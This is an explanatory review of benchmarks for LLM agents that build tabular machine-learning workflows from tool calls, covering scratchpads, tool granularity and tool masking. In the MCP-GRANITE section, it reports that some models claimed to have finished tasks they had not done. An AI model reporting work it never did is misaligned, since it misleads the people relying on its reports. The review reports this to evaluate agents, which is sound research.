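# Evaluating LLM agents that use tools to carry out machine-learning workflows

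## What does an agent do when it carries out a machine-learning workflow with tools?

An agent is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, running in a loop. The model chooses an action, and a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing again. Researchers have been testing agents on machine-learning work, in which the agent takes a table of data, cleans it, trains a predictive model on it and submits predictions. In some tests the agent writes its own code. In others it gets a fixed list of ready-made functions, or tools, such as one that loads a table and one that fits a model, and has to call them in a workable order to finish the job.

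### The loop and the tool call

The harness is the program around the model. It starts a run by giving the model a task description and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the arguments it takes. The model replies with some reasoning, a tool call, or both. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses close to the simplest version of this loop. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for programs to offer tools to language models.) Its loop stops when the model replies without a tool call, or after 100 turns or an hour. The method is called ReAct when the model alternates reasoning and action along a single path, without going back to try another branch. The full record of a run, including the reasoning, calls and results, is called a trajectory.

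A tool call is a small piece of structured text. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop whose tools include `return_delivered_order_items`, which takes an order number, a list of item numbers and a payment method. To return one water bottle, the model writes the tool's name, the order number, a one-item list and the identifier of the customer's credit card. The model has no direct access to the order database. The tool is an ordinary Python function that changes the database and returns text. If the payment method does not belong to that customer, the text is an error message, and the model can read it and try again.

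In machine-learning workflows, an agent often has to pass a table with thousands of rows or a fitted model from one tool to the next, and it can't write these out in a tool call. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a scratchpad, an in-memory store that keeps each tool output under a name the agent chooses. Later calls use only the name. The paper also models the agent's loop as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a sequence of choices. The state is the whole history so far plus every stored table and model. An action is a tool call paired with some reasoning, and either may be empty. Calls to the same tool with different argument values count as different actions, so the benchmark's 61 tools give the agent far more than 61 possible actions.

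### From a data file to a submission

The tasks in ML-Tool-Bench are tabular. Each row of the table is a case (a passenger, a house, a taxi ride), most columns are features that describe the case, and one column, the target, is what the model has to predict. The rows serve three purposes, and much of the craft lies in keeping them apart:

- **Training data** are rows with known targets, from which the model learns.
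- **Validation data** are rows with known targets that the agent holds back from training, so that it can compare models and settings on cases they have not seen. A common variant is cross-validation: cut the training rows into, say, five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, rotate until each part has had its turn, and average the five scores.
- **Test data** are rows whose targets the agent never sees. The final score comes from these.

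Chittepu and colleagues divide the work into ten stages. The agent loads the training data, loads the test data, joins the two, fills in or removes missing values, and engineers features, which includes turning text columns into numbers. It then splits the joined data back into training and test tables, separates the features from the target in the training table, extracts the features from the test table, fits and tunes a model, and writes the predictions to a file.

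One of the 15 tasks is Spaceship Titanic. In its fictional scenario, a spaceship carrying almost 13,000 passengers hits a spacetime anomaly that transports nearly half of them to another dimension, and the agent must predict which ones. The columns include each passenger's home planet, cabin, age and spending at five on-board amenities. The target, `Transported`, is true or false. A minimal solution looks like this:

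| Step | Tool | What goes in | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_data`, twice | The paths of the training and test files | Two tables in the scratchpad |
| 2 | `concatenate_train_test` | Both tables | One table, with extra columns that record where each row came from |
| 3 | `fillna_with_mode` | The joined table | The same table, with each gap now holding its column's most common value |
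| 4 | `label_encode` | The joined table | The same table, with numbers in place of text such as planet names |
| 5 | `split_combined_into_train_test` | The joined table | Two tables again |
| 6 | `convert_dataframe_to_features_target`, twice | Each table, and the name of the target column | `X_train` and `Y_train`; `X_test` |
| 7 | `tune_catboost_classifier` | `X_train` and `Y_train` | A fitted model, its best settings and a cross-validation score |
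| 8 | `predict_target` | The model and `X_test` | A table of predictions |
| 9 | `save_dataframe_to_csv` | The predictions and a file path | The submission file on disk |

Steps 1 to 5 are an illustration based on the benchmark's tool list. The remaining steps follow the end of a successful ReAct run by GPT-4.1-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2025), which Chittepu and colleagues print call by call. The run tunes CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, but their tool list only has a function for fitting it, so the list is evidently incomplete. The tuning tool returned a score of 0.801, meaning that the CatBoost model was right about roughly four in five passengers in cross-validation.

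The agent next called an evaluation tool on `X_train`, the rows the model had just learned from. That score is almost useless for judging how the model will do on new passengers, and the agent already had a better estimate from cross-validation. The call did no harm, and the agent went on to make predictions, save the model and write the file. The whole run took 40 tool calls and just under two minutes, used about a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and cost 16 cents. The token count seems high for such a small job, presumably because the harness sends the growing history back to the language model at every step.

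### Kaggle, percentiles and medals

Spaceship Titanic comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each competition supplies data and sets a metric. Entrants upload predictions for the test rows and are ranked, usually on two leaderboards. The public one gives them feedback while the competition runs, and the private one, which uses other test rows, determines the final ranking. Entrants can overfit to the public board by tuning their submissions to it. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) saw this happening and used the private board for their comparisons in *MLE-bench*, whereas Chittepu and colleagues use the public one.

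The ReAct run above reached a leaderboard percentile of 54.92, meaning that its submission beat about 55% of the entries. Kaggle keeps the test answers secret, so a benchmark needs its own answers to score thousands of runs. Chittepu and colleagues therefore set aside a fifth of the training rows they sampled, score the agent on those, and look up where that score would have placed on the leaderboard. The percentile is an estimate because the agent and the human entrants were scored on different test rows.

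Medals set a much higher bar, which depends on the number of teams in the competition. The top 40% earn at least a bronze when there are fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 when there are 250 to 999, and the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more. In large competitions, gold goes to the top ten teams plus one more for every 500 entrants. In a field of 1,000, a percentile of 55 means a rank of about 450, while the last bronze goes to rank 100. An agent can therefore complete the workflow correctly and beat half the field without coming close to a medal, so percentiles from one benchmark and medal rates from another are not directly comparable.

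### Three kinds of benchmark

Benchmarks for agents differ most in what they let the agent do. Function-calling benchmarks supply tools and test whether the model picks the right one, fills in the arguments correctly and, in the harder parts, keeps track of a dialogue. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents BFCL as the standard test of this skill. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives an example of a typical simple item, which supplies a compound-interest function and asks for a five-year return. The model has to find the principal, the rate and the period in the request and assign each to the right argument.

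BFCL's early checks compared the text of a call with a reference answer, and later ones ran the call. In the multi-turn part, the model works on simulated services such as a file system or a trading account, and after each user message the checker compares the state of those services with the state that the reference calls produce (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026, *CAREFUL-Bench*). The current version, V4, adds web search and memory, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* documentation. Still, only 800 of its 5,088 samples are multi-turn and 665 are agentic, according to *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026). The user in the multi-turn part is a fixed script. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *Asking Earns Nothing* that it never answers a question, so a model that asks for confirmation where the reference has a call fails the item.

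τ-bench handles the dialogue differently. A second language model plays the customer, with a hidden instruction about what it wants, and the agent must follow a written company policy while it looks things up and changes them. There are 115 retail tasks with 15 tools and 50 airline tasks with 13. A run succeeds if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer the facts that the task requires. Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that all of *k* separate attempts at a task succeed. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt in 2024, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

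Other benchmarks set machine-learning tasks and let the agent write code. MLAgentBench, from 2024, has 13 tasks in which the agent reads files, edits them and runs programs. MLE-bench is larger, with 75 Kaggle competitions that include images, text and sound as well as tables. In the original experiments, each run had up to 24 hours and one graphics processor. The agent only has to submit a file of predictions, and there are few limits on how it produces them, but they must come from a model it has built and not from its memory of the answers. The best agent of 2024 won medals in 16.9% of the competitions, but that figure is now out of date. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six out of seven competitions selected from the benchmark's easier group.

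The distinction between these benchmarks and the tool-based ones is not sharp, because MLAgentBench's own agent also acts by calling tools, for instance to run a script. But a tool that runs any script lets the agent do anything Python can, whereas `fillna_with_mode` only fills missing values with the most common value.

That restriction defines the third kind, the tool-based workflow benchmark, where the agent has to build the whole solution out of typed calls. ML-Tool-Bench is the clearest example. Ma, Huang and colleagues' *M&m's* (2024) is a partial forerunner. It has more than 4,000 multi-step tasks over 33 tools, some of them machine-learning models, but the agent chains existing models together, whereas in ML-Tool-Bench it has to train one.

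### How long are the chains?

Chittepu and colleagues justify ML-Tool-Bench partly by the number of tool calls that machine-learning workflows need. They write that these workflows need 20 or more calls, while earlier tool benchmarks, including the multi-turn version of BFCL, need one to three. As a general statement about tool benchmarks, this was already untrue when ML-Tool-Bench first appeared in December 2025.

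Whether BFCL fits the claim depends on whether calls are counted per message or per conversation. Kovalenko and Redchych count 1,142 reference calls in the 200 conversations of the basic multi-turn category, spread over 734 user messages. The average of 1.6 calls per message fits the claim, but the average of 5.7 per conversation is too high. Since services keep their state from one message to the next, the conversation seems the fairer comparison with a complete workflow. τ-bench is at the top of the range, with 3.0 reference calls per task as counted by Singh, Saeidi and colleagues in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026). Agents probably make more calls than that, because Yao and colleagues' reference answers record changes to the database, while the agent is free to make whatever lookups it needs. Gholami, King and Flanigan note in *ToolTurns* (2026) that most large benchmarks still pose isolated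 requests, so the claim is better supported for most of the field.

But benchmarks with long chains of tool calls existed before ML-Tool-Bench. MCPMark, from September 2025, sets 127 tasks in applications such as Notion, GitHub and a PostgreSQL database, and models made an average of 17.4 tool calls per task. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, has 108 tasks across 32 applications. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 26.8 rounds of tool calling on these tasks, compared with 3.8 on BFCL's multi-turn set. A round can contain several calls, so these figures can't be compared directly with counts of individual calls, but 26.8 rounds clearly puts these tasks in the same range of length as ML-Tool-Bench's.

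The "20 or more" calls are better read as what agents use in a decent attempt than as the minimum the task requires. On Spaceship Titanic, the successful runs that Chittepu and colleagues print used between 23 and 80 calls, depending on the planning method. The chain in the table above should get from the raw files to a submission in 11 calls, though it would probably score worse because it tries only one kind of model and creates no new features.

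Machine-learning chains do differ in what one call passes to the next. BFCL's arguments are strings and numbers, according to Chittepu and colleagues. In a workflow like the one above, nearly every call takes in a table or model that an earlier call made. A badly filled column at step 3 therefore goes into the model at step 7 and affects the predictions at step 8, quite possibly without an error message.

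## How is a tool set for machine-learning work designed?

Whoever designs a benchmark's tools decides in advance what an agent can do to the data. Chittepu and colleagues count ML-Tool-Bench's 61 tools by workflow stage: 6 for loading data, 9 for cleaning it, 30 for feature engineering, 10 for modelling, and 10 for evaluation and prediction. The counts add up to 65 because some tools belong to more than one stage.

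### What the 61 tools do

The feature-engineering tools are the most varied. An agent can use them to compute a column from an arithmetic expression, extract the month from a date, or average one column within groups defined by another. It can also split a text column at a chosen character, which turns Spaceship Titanic's cabin codes (deck/number/side) into three usable columns. Many tools in the set overlap. Eight fill missing values, for instance with the mean, the median or the most common value. Two convert text columns to numbers by different methods, and a third does the same conversion but takes the method as an argument.

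The choice of models is much narrower. The tools offer linear regression, logistic regression and four methods that combine many decision trees: random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Each of the four has one version for predicting numbers and another for predicting categories. Chittepu and colleagues leave out everything else, including neural networks, because tree-based methods do so well on tabular Kaggle tasks. That reason is sensible, but it means they have made much of the choice of model before the agent starts.

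The published list of 61 tools omits the tuning functions that agents call in the sample runs. So either the agents had more than 61 tools, or the tuning functions replaced the fitting functions. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results should take the tools from the benchmark's code.

Chittepu and colleagues chose a small, fixed set of tools that is adequate for the competitions they use. They accept that a very large collection, say several hundred tools, would be the most flexible, but each added tool gives the agent more to choose from at every step and makes planning harder.

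### Why there are far more than 61 actions

Each combination of argument values is a separate action, so even a simple tool offers thousands of actions. For example, `fillna_with_mode` takes a table and an optional list of columns to fill. Spaceship Titanic has 12 columns besides the passenger's identifier and the target, and the agent can pass any non-empty subset of them, which gives 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible calls on one table. `fillna_with_value` also takes the value to fill in, and `create_numeric_feature` takes any arithmetic expression, so the number of possible calls to either tool has no practical limit.

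The choices also multiply from step to step. Even with only 61 possible actions, an agent could make 61¹¹, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, different sequences of 11 calls, the length of the minimal Spaceship Titanic chain in the previous section. No search method can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Nearly all of these sequences are useless, since an agent can't fit a model before loading data, and a language model doesn't choose at random. The methods that Chittepu and colleagues test all depend on the language model to propose a few promising calls at each step.

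### Passing tables and models by name

Without the scratchpad, the language model would have to write out every table it passes to a tool. To encode the text columns of a table with 10,000 rows and 14 columns, the model would have to copy all 140,000 values into the call, read the encoded table that came back, and copy that table into the next call. A single copying mistake would change the data, probably without an error message.

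Copying fails even on much smaller inputs. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on predicting when industrial equipment will fail. One of its tools computes the average error of a set of predictions and takes both the predictions and the true values as text. Mistral Medium cut off arrays of 100 numbers and failed all five tasks of this type in the comparison. Llama 4 Maverick sent the numbers in pieces, combined the results outside the tool and solved three of the five.

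Fitted models are even harder to pass as text. A CatBoost model is an object in the computer's memory made up of many trees and their splitting rules. A program can turn it into a long string of bytes, but the language model would have to reproduce that string exactly.

Chittepu and colleagues reject the simplest solution to this, which is to keep one table and one model in the program and let every tool modify them in place, so that the agent never has to pass anything. Their reason is that a single bad call can corrupt the table and force the agent to start again. The agent also couldn't keep two versions of a table and compare them. The scratchpad avoids both problems because it can hold any number of objects.

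The successful ReAct run on Spaceship Titanic shows what a call that uses the scratchpad looks like. The call to `predict_target` has three parts:

- **`bindings`** link the function's inputs to stored objects, here `model` to `best_estimator` and `X_data` to `X_test`.
- **`func_kwargs`** holds the ordinary values that the language model can write out itself, here just a label for the model.
- **`output`** gives the name for the result, `test_predictions`.

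The program looks up the two stored objects, runs the function on them, stores the table of predictions and sends the agent a short message. The agent never receives the full table. To check a table's contents, it has to call another tool that returns a summary.

Chittepu and colleagues did not have to rewrite each tool for this. They wrote four wrappers, pieces of code that turn an ordinary Python function into a tool that works with names, so other people can add functions of their own. The wrappers differ in whether they read from the scratchpad, write to it, or both:

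| Wrapper | What it does | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Set | Stores a new object | `read_csv` loads a table and stores it under a given name |
| Get | Reads an object and returns text | `get_dataframe_summary` describes a table |
| Get-and-set | Reads one object and stores another | `fit_randomforest_model` reads a table and stores a fitted model |
| Override | Reads an object and replaces it | `cast_column` changes a column's type and stores the new table in place of the old one |

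The difference between get-and-set and override matters when an agent makes a mistake. A get-and-set call leaves the original object in place, whereas an override replaces it. But an agent can also overwrite an object by reusing its name. In one run, the agent drops three columns from `combined_df` and stores the result as `combined_df`. The scratchpad lets the agent keep a safe copy, but the agent has to choose to do so.

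In the ReAct run, the agent asked to store the tuning result as `catboost_tuning_result`, but the next calls use `best_estimator`. The tuning function returns several objects, and the wrapper evidently gives each its own name. The printed runs that tune LightGBM also use `best_estimator`. If that name is fixed, a second tuned model would replace the first, making it harder for an agent to compare them.

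The agent can pass tables and models by name, but this doesn't work for every kind of argument. `apply_custom_function` requires a Python function. In a failed ReAct run, the agent wrote a one-line function to extract the deck letter from the cabin code. The tool received it as text and returned the error "'str' object is not callable", and the agent then tried again with an empty value. No call in this format can work, because the agent can only send text and other simple values. `fillna_with_custom_function` presumably has the same problem. The agent could have used `split_string_column` instead, but the error message didn't mention it. A single trial call before the benchmark's release would have revealed this fault.

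### Going back to an earlier state

A tree search tries several possible next tool calls and may return to an earlier point if a branch looks poor. If all branches shared one scratchpad, going back would not restore the earlier state, because objects from the abandoned branch would still be there and some older objects might have changed.

Chittepu and colleagues therefore give every node in the search tree its own scratchpad, where a node is the state after one more step. The scratchpad S(v) of a node v holds only what the call at that node produced. The agent at v can use everything on the path that led there:

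S\*(v) = ⋃ S(u), for all nodes u on the path from the root to v.

Suppose an agent has loaded a table as `train`. In one branch it fills the missing values with the median and stores the result as `clean`. In another it drops the incomplete rows and also stores the result as `clean`. Both branches can use `train`, but neither can use the other's `clean`. The search goes back by continuing from the earlier node, whose path doesn't include the later objects, so it doesn't have to undo anything or copy the whole memory at every node.

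The formula doesn't specify what happens when two nodes on the same path store different objects under one name. For the override wrapper to work, the more recent object must take precedence. The scheme also covers only objects in memory. If a branch saves a submission file to disk, the file stays there after the search leaves that branch.

### Choosing tools from published methods or from failures

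PHMForge has 39 tools on three MCP servers. Fifteen load data, train and run prediction models, and analyse engine health. Another seven deal mostly with maintenance costs and safety rules, and 17 are for lithium-ion batteries. Each task needs between three and seven tools. Data sets and trained models stay on the server, and the agent refers to them by data set name, battery identifier or file path. This works much like a scratchpad for stored data, but the agent still has to pass predictions from one tool to another, which is why the calls contained the 100-number arrays.

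Li and colleagues built these tools around published algorithms and industry standards. They wanted to avoid stand-ins that return made-up results, because these make it hard to tell whether the agent or the tool caused a failure. With real algorithms, they argue, a failure can be attributed to the agent's reasoning.

That seems too strong, because a real algorithm can also give a bad answer. The battery server offers six ways to predict how many charge cycles a battery has left, and their average errors in the paper's own test range from 13.5 to 45.4 cycles. Li and colleagues report that for one battery, the forecast of the tool built on Chronos (a general model for predicting time series) never reaches the level at which the battery counts as worn out. The tool then returns the longest forecast it can make as if it were an estimate, so an agent that calls it correctly still gets a wrong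 number. Choosing a good predictor may be part of the agent's job, but then the agent needs some way to find out which one to trust.

They also chose tool names that share few words with the tasks, so that an agent can't find the right tool by matching words. By contrast, ML-Tool-Bench has a tool called `fillna_with_median` for filling missing values with the median.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead started from agents' failures when designing the tools in *MLToolBench*. Its 67 diagnostic tools inspect data, code and results, but the agent must make any changes to the solution itself. They supplement 17 basic actions, such as editing files and running code. Seven of the diagnostic tools are for general use, including one that passes a dummy input through a neural network and reports the shape of the data at each layer. The other 60 are for particular kinds of data: 12 for tables,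 15 for time series, 17 for text, 8 for images and 8 for graphs.

Yu and colleagues select tools by looking at a failed run and asking what information the agent was missing. They write a tool that would supply that information and let the agent retry the same task with the tool. If this resolves the original failure, they keep the tool, and if not, they revise it and test it again.

This procedure ties every tool to a real problem, but it is a weak test of usefulness. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and the procedure doesn't include a second attempt without the tool for comparison. Some tools may have been included by luck, especially after several rounds of revision. Access to the suite alone did not reliably raise success.

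An agent's prompt usually lists only the tools selected for the task or matched to its kind of data, rather than all 67. The agent can still call a tool that the prompt leaves out. The tool registry also doesn't prevent the diagnostics from accessing held-out labels, so a benchmark that uses these diagnostics needs a separate safeguard against data leakage.

### How much should one tool do?

ML-Tool-Bench has separate tools for filling missing values with the mean, the median and the most common value, though a single tool with a `method` argument could do all three. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice, though not on machine-learning tools. It has 81 tasks in nine areas, including smart homes, warehouses and healthcare, and offers the same underlying functions at four levels of granularity.

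One task is to switch on a home's night security, which involves locking the doors, starting the cameras, checking a sensor and creating an alarm rule. The finest level has one tool per operation, such as `read_sensor`. The next level has four broader tools, such as `set_room_mode`. The third has two, one for looking things up and one for changing them. The coarsest level has a single tool, `smart_home`, and the agent has to specify the operation in the arguments.

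Nine models, small enough to run on local hardware, made 8,748 runs in total. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Four tools worked best for eight of the nine models. Paschalides and colleagues attribute this to a balance between the difficulty of choosing a tool and the difficulty of writing a call. Having many tools makes the choice harder but each call simpler, while having only one removes the choice but requires every call to specify the operation, the target and all the settings. In more than a quarter of the single-tool runs, the models made no valid call. Some reported that they had finished the task when they had done nothing, and others tried to use remembered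 tool names that didn't exist on the server.

The four-tool version also makes the task shorter, which makes the result harder to interpret. Night security takes eight calls at the finest level and three with four tools, so the broader tools leave the agent less to plan. The shorter task may also explain part of the increase in correct arguments, because the score counts every argument of a missing call as wrong, and an agent that needs fewer calls has fewer chances to leave one out.

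Paschalides and colleagues also stress that Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did better at the best level of granularity than GPT-OSS, with 20.9 billion, did at a poorly matched level. But Llama 3.2 also did better when both models had the same four tools, completing 61% of tasks against 44% for GPT-OSS. More than half of GPT-OSS's runs ended in errors, mostly because of malformed calls. The result therefore reflects differences between these two models more than the effect of granularity.

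In a set of 61 machine-learning tools, combining the eight filling tools into one would give the agent fewer tools to choose from, but the agent would need just as many calls. The gain might be smaller than in the smart-home example, and larger models may depend less on the tool design. I still expect very coarse tools to be a bad idea, since a single `do_machine_learning` tool would need an enormous list of possible arguments.

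Designers may also split a tool for reasons unrelated to the agent's success. PHMForge offers two versions of a forecasting model called TTM, one as its makers trained it and one trained further on battery data. Li and colleagues made them separate tools, rather than one tool with a setting, so that nobody could mix up the two sets of results.

### Tools that remember

A stateless tool, such as one that computes square roots, gives a result that doesn't depend on earlier calls. With a stateful tool, the same call can give different results depending on what the agent has already done. For example, calling `label_encode` on `combined_df` gives one result before the agent fills in the missing values and another afterward.

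*MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) leaves out stateful servers. Three people spent seven days checking 369 candidate MCP servers, and 33 were kept, with 188 tools in total. The servers also had to run reliably and work mainly with text. Guo and colleagues argue that stateful servers make results harder to reproduce, because the benchmark has to set up the right starting state for every task, track the changes and then reset everything.

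This is reasonable for their purpose, but a machine-learning workflow needs state because later calls build on the results of earlier ones. A benchmark for such work therefore has to handle the resets that Guo and colleagues avoided. Paschalides and colleagues start a fresh copy of the server, with the same test data, for each experimental condition. The scratchpads in ML-Tool-Bench serve part of the same function.

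A tool can also keep state that its interface doesn't show. One of PHMForge's battery tools trains a neural network and saves it for later use, although the agent only names a battery and gets an answer. In an early run, this tool's error was suspiciously low because the saved network came from an older, synthetic data set. Li and colleagues now store a fingerprint of the data, the correct answers and the training settings with each saved network. If any of these change, the tool trains a new network.

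### Tasks that fit the tools

Chittepu and colleagues chose their 15 competitions so that agents could solve them with the 61 tools, and they designed the tools to be adequate for such competitions. In PHMForge, the same experts wrote the tools and the tasks. Before release, one of them tried to solve every task with the tools, and the group revised or rejected any that this person couldn't solve. Guo and colleagues had a language model write their tasks and required the tools selected for each task to be enough to complete it.

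Using only tasks that the tools can solve makes sense if the aim is to compare agents. Every agent fails on a task the tools can't solve, so the result doesn't show which one plans better. Chittepu and colleagues also had to limit the tasks because they kept the tool set small to make planning manageable, and a small set can only cover some tasks.

These benchmarks therefore don't test whether an agent notices that it lacks the right tool. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leans towards measuring how agents combine existing tools rather than "identifying when no tool suffices", and they suggest treating what remains of the problem as an upper limit. They see two partial remedies: a mode in which the agent has to find the relevant tools and data on its own, and a test of whether agents can apply what works on one type of equipment to another.

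Neither remedy addresses the main problem, because the tasks can still be solved. An agent that has to search the whole catalogue still faces a task that an expert has solved with tools from that catalogue, and moving from bearings to motors makes the task harder but not impossible. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues removed all the specialised tools, but they counted how many tasks the agent completed, not whether it reported that something was missing.

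A direct test would remove a tool that the task needs and give credit to an agent that stops and reports that it is missing. This situation comes up often in ordinary data work. Suppose the most useful column in a table contains customers' written complaints. ML-Tool-Bench's tools can search that text for fixed patterns, replace each complaint with a number or delete the column, but they can't make much use of what the customers wrote. An agent could do any of these things, fit a model and write a valid submission. A good analyst would tell the client that the job needs other tools, but that is never the right answer in any of these three benchmarks.

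## How are tools assigned to subtasks, and how much does that help the agent?

An agent that sees all 61 tools in ML-Tool-Bench can try to fit a model before it has loaded any data. With tool masking, the harness prevents such mistakes by dividing the workflow into subtasks and showing the agent only the tools assigned to the current one. Chittepu and colleagues use masking in Hierarchical MCTS, a tree search that completes the subtasks one after another. Masking seems to help this method a lot, but someone must first put the subtasks in order, which is a large part of planning a workflow.

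### The ten subtasks and their checks

A program decides whether each subtask is complete by inspecting the objects in the scratchpad and the log of tool calls.

| Subtask | Complete when |
|---|---|
| 1. Load the training data | The training table is in the scratchpad |
| 2. Load the test data | The test table, which has no target column, is in the scratchpad |
| 3. Join the two tables | One table holds the rows of both |
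| 4. Clean the data | The joined table has no missing values |
| 5. Engineer features | Every text column has a suitable encoding, and the number of columns is still reasonable |
| 6. Split the data | The joined table is two tables again |
| 7. Separate the training features from the target | Both are in the scratchpad, and the agent named the right target column |
| 8. Extract the test features | They are in the scratchpad, and the call had the right arguments |
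| 9. Fit a model | A model fitted to the training data exists |
| 10. Create the submission | A valid file of predictions for the test rows is on disk |

Most of these checks test whether the agent did a step, not whether it did the step well. For example, an agent can pass the cleaning check by replacing every missing age with zero. The limit on columns does catch one common mistake. One-hot encoding gives each distinct value its own column, so applying it to passengers' names in Spaceship Titanic would add thousands of columns.

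The cleaning check also covers the target column, which is empty for every test row in the joined table. The agent therefore has to fill the empty cells with dummy values and discard them later. If it instead called `drop_rows_with_missing` with the default settings, it would presumably delete every test row, and the joined table would still pass the check as the paper describes it. The run would fail only later, when there were no test rows left to predict.

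When a check fails, the agent gets a message with the reason, for example that some columns still contain text. Chittepu and colleagues give this feedback to all their MCTS methods but not to ReAct.

### Matching tools to subtasks

Chittepu and colleagues used a coding agent to assign the tools. They gave it a description of each subtask and the docstring of each tool, a short text that explains what a function does and what arguments it takes. The coding agent chose the tools needed for each subtask, and one author then checked that the selections were sufficient and corrected some minor errors. Chittepu and colleagues recommend this procedure for other domains too.

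It makes sense that the author checked whether the assigned tools were sufficient, because a missing tool can make a subtask impossible, while an extra one just gives the agent another option to ignore. But a docstring only describes what a tool should do, so neither the coding agent nor a reviewer who relied on docstrings would learn that `apply_custom_function` fails on every call. The paper also doesn't report how many assignments the author had to change, so it's hard to judge how well the procedure would work with a less expert reviewer.

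A poor assignment can be worse than none. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, gave four models 102 short tasks involving calendars, email and files. There were 100 simulated tools, and the harness chose which of them to show at each step:

| Tools shown | Average number per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% |
| The five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% |
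| Every tool whose inputs are available | 5.7 | 65% |
| Every tool on the shortest route to the goal | 1.9 | 99% |
| Only the next tool on that route | 1 | 99% |

Keyword matching hid at least 90 tools, sometimes including the right one, and the models did worse than when they could see every tool. The 99% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the harness determines the route and shows the model a single tool, so the model only has to fill in the arguments.

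*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off on simple function-calling requests. When Claude saw only the top-ranked tool, it always chose correctly if that tool was the right one, but the top-ranked tool was right for only 65.0% of requests. Showing five tools gave the best overall accuracy, 73.3%.

### How much masking shrinks the search

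Recall that 61 tools allow about 4 × 10¹⁹ sequences of 11 calls, the length of the minimal Spaceship Titanic chain. To estimate the number with masking, suppose that each subtask gets all the tools that Chittepu and colleagues count for its broader stage. The agent then has 6 tools for the two loading calls and the join, 9 for cleaning, 30 for each of the four calls that encode, split and extract, and 10 for each of the last three:

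6³ × 9 × 30⁴ × 10³ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹²

Masking leaves about one sequence in 28 million, but the completion checks shrink the search much more. An agent that knows when a subtask is complete can try tools for that subtask until one passes the check and then move on, instead of trying whole sequences. The numbers of options for the subtasks therefore add up instead of multiplying.

In the minimal chain, nine subtasks take one call each and the last takes two. With all 61 tools available, the agent has at most 9 × 61 + 61² = 4,270 options. Masking reduces this to 3 × 6 + 9 + 4 × 30 + 10 + 10² = 257.

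| | Search over whole sequences | Search one subtask at a time |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 tools visible | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4,270 |
| Tools masked | 1.6 × 10¹² | 257 |

The calculation simplifies real searches. Hierarchical MCTS looks for several solutions to each subtask, because the first may lead to a poor model. The calculation also ignores tool arguments, which masking doesn't restrict. Masking helps least where the agent has the most freedom. It hides nine-tenths of the tools during loading but only half during feature engineering.

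### The masking experiment

Chittepu and colleagues ran Hierarchical MCTS with and without masking on five of their 15 competitions, using GPT-4.1-mini. Without masking, the agent saw all 61 tools during every subtask. The table shows consistency (the share of ten runs that ended in a valid trajectory) and the median leaderboard percentile.

| Competition | Consistency, masked | Consistency, unmasked | Percentile, masked | Percentile, unmasked |
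|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceship Titanic | 0.5 | 0 | 28.01 | 0 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank churn | 0.9 | 0.3 | 31.57 | 0 |
| Santander transactions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.27 | 0 |
| New York taxi fares | 0.8 | 0.4 | 21.10 | 0 |
| **Median** | **0.8** | **0.3** | **21.10** | **0** |

In total, 34 of 50 runs succeeded with masking and 12 of 50 without. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but results for single competitions are noisy. In the paper's main experiment, the same method and model succeeded in two of ten runs on Spaceship Titanic, compared with five here, and in six of ten on the mushroom competition, compared with three here. The main experiment's total for these five competitions was almost the same, at 33 of 50.

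Without masking, the median percentile falls from 21.10 to 0 because a failed run counts as 0 and more than half the runs failed in every competition. The drop therefore adds little to the failure count, and it doesn't show how good the 12 valid submissions were.

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that masking and the division into subtasks are both critical, but their experiment tests only masking. Both versions of the agent had the same ten subtasks in the same order, with the same checks and feedback, so the comparison is between the two cells in the right-hand column of the search table above. Measuring how much the division into subtasks helps would require another version without the subtasks and their checks.

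Another result in the same paper suggests that agents can do well without masking. MCTS-Shaped, a tree search that rewards the agent for each completed stage, leaves all 61 tools visible throughout. On the same five competitions, 30 of its 50 runs succeeded, with a median consistency of 0.7 and a median percentile of 16.99. It succeeded only once on taxi fares, compared with eight times for masked Hierarchical MCTS, but was slightly ahead on the other four competitions combined, with 29 successes to 26.

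Masking may therefore fix a weakness specific to Hierarchical MCTS, which gives up if it finds no solution to a subtask within a fixed number of steps. When the model can see every tool, it may use up those steps on work that belongs to a later subtask. MCTS-Shaped has no separate limit for each subtask, so working ahead does less harm there. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

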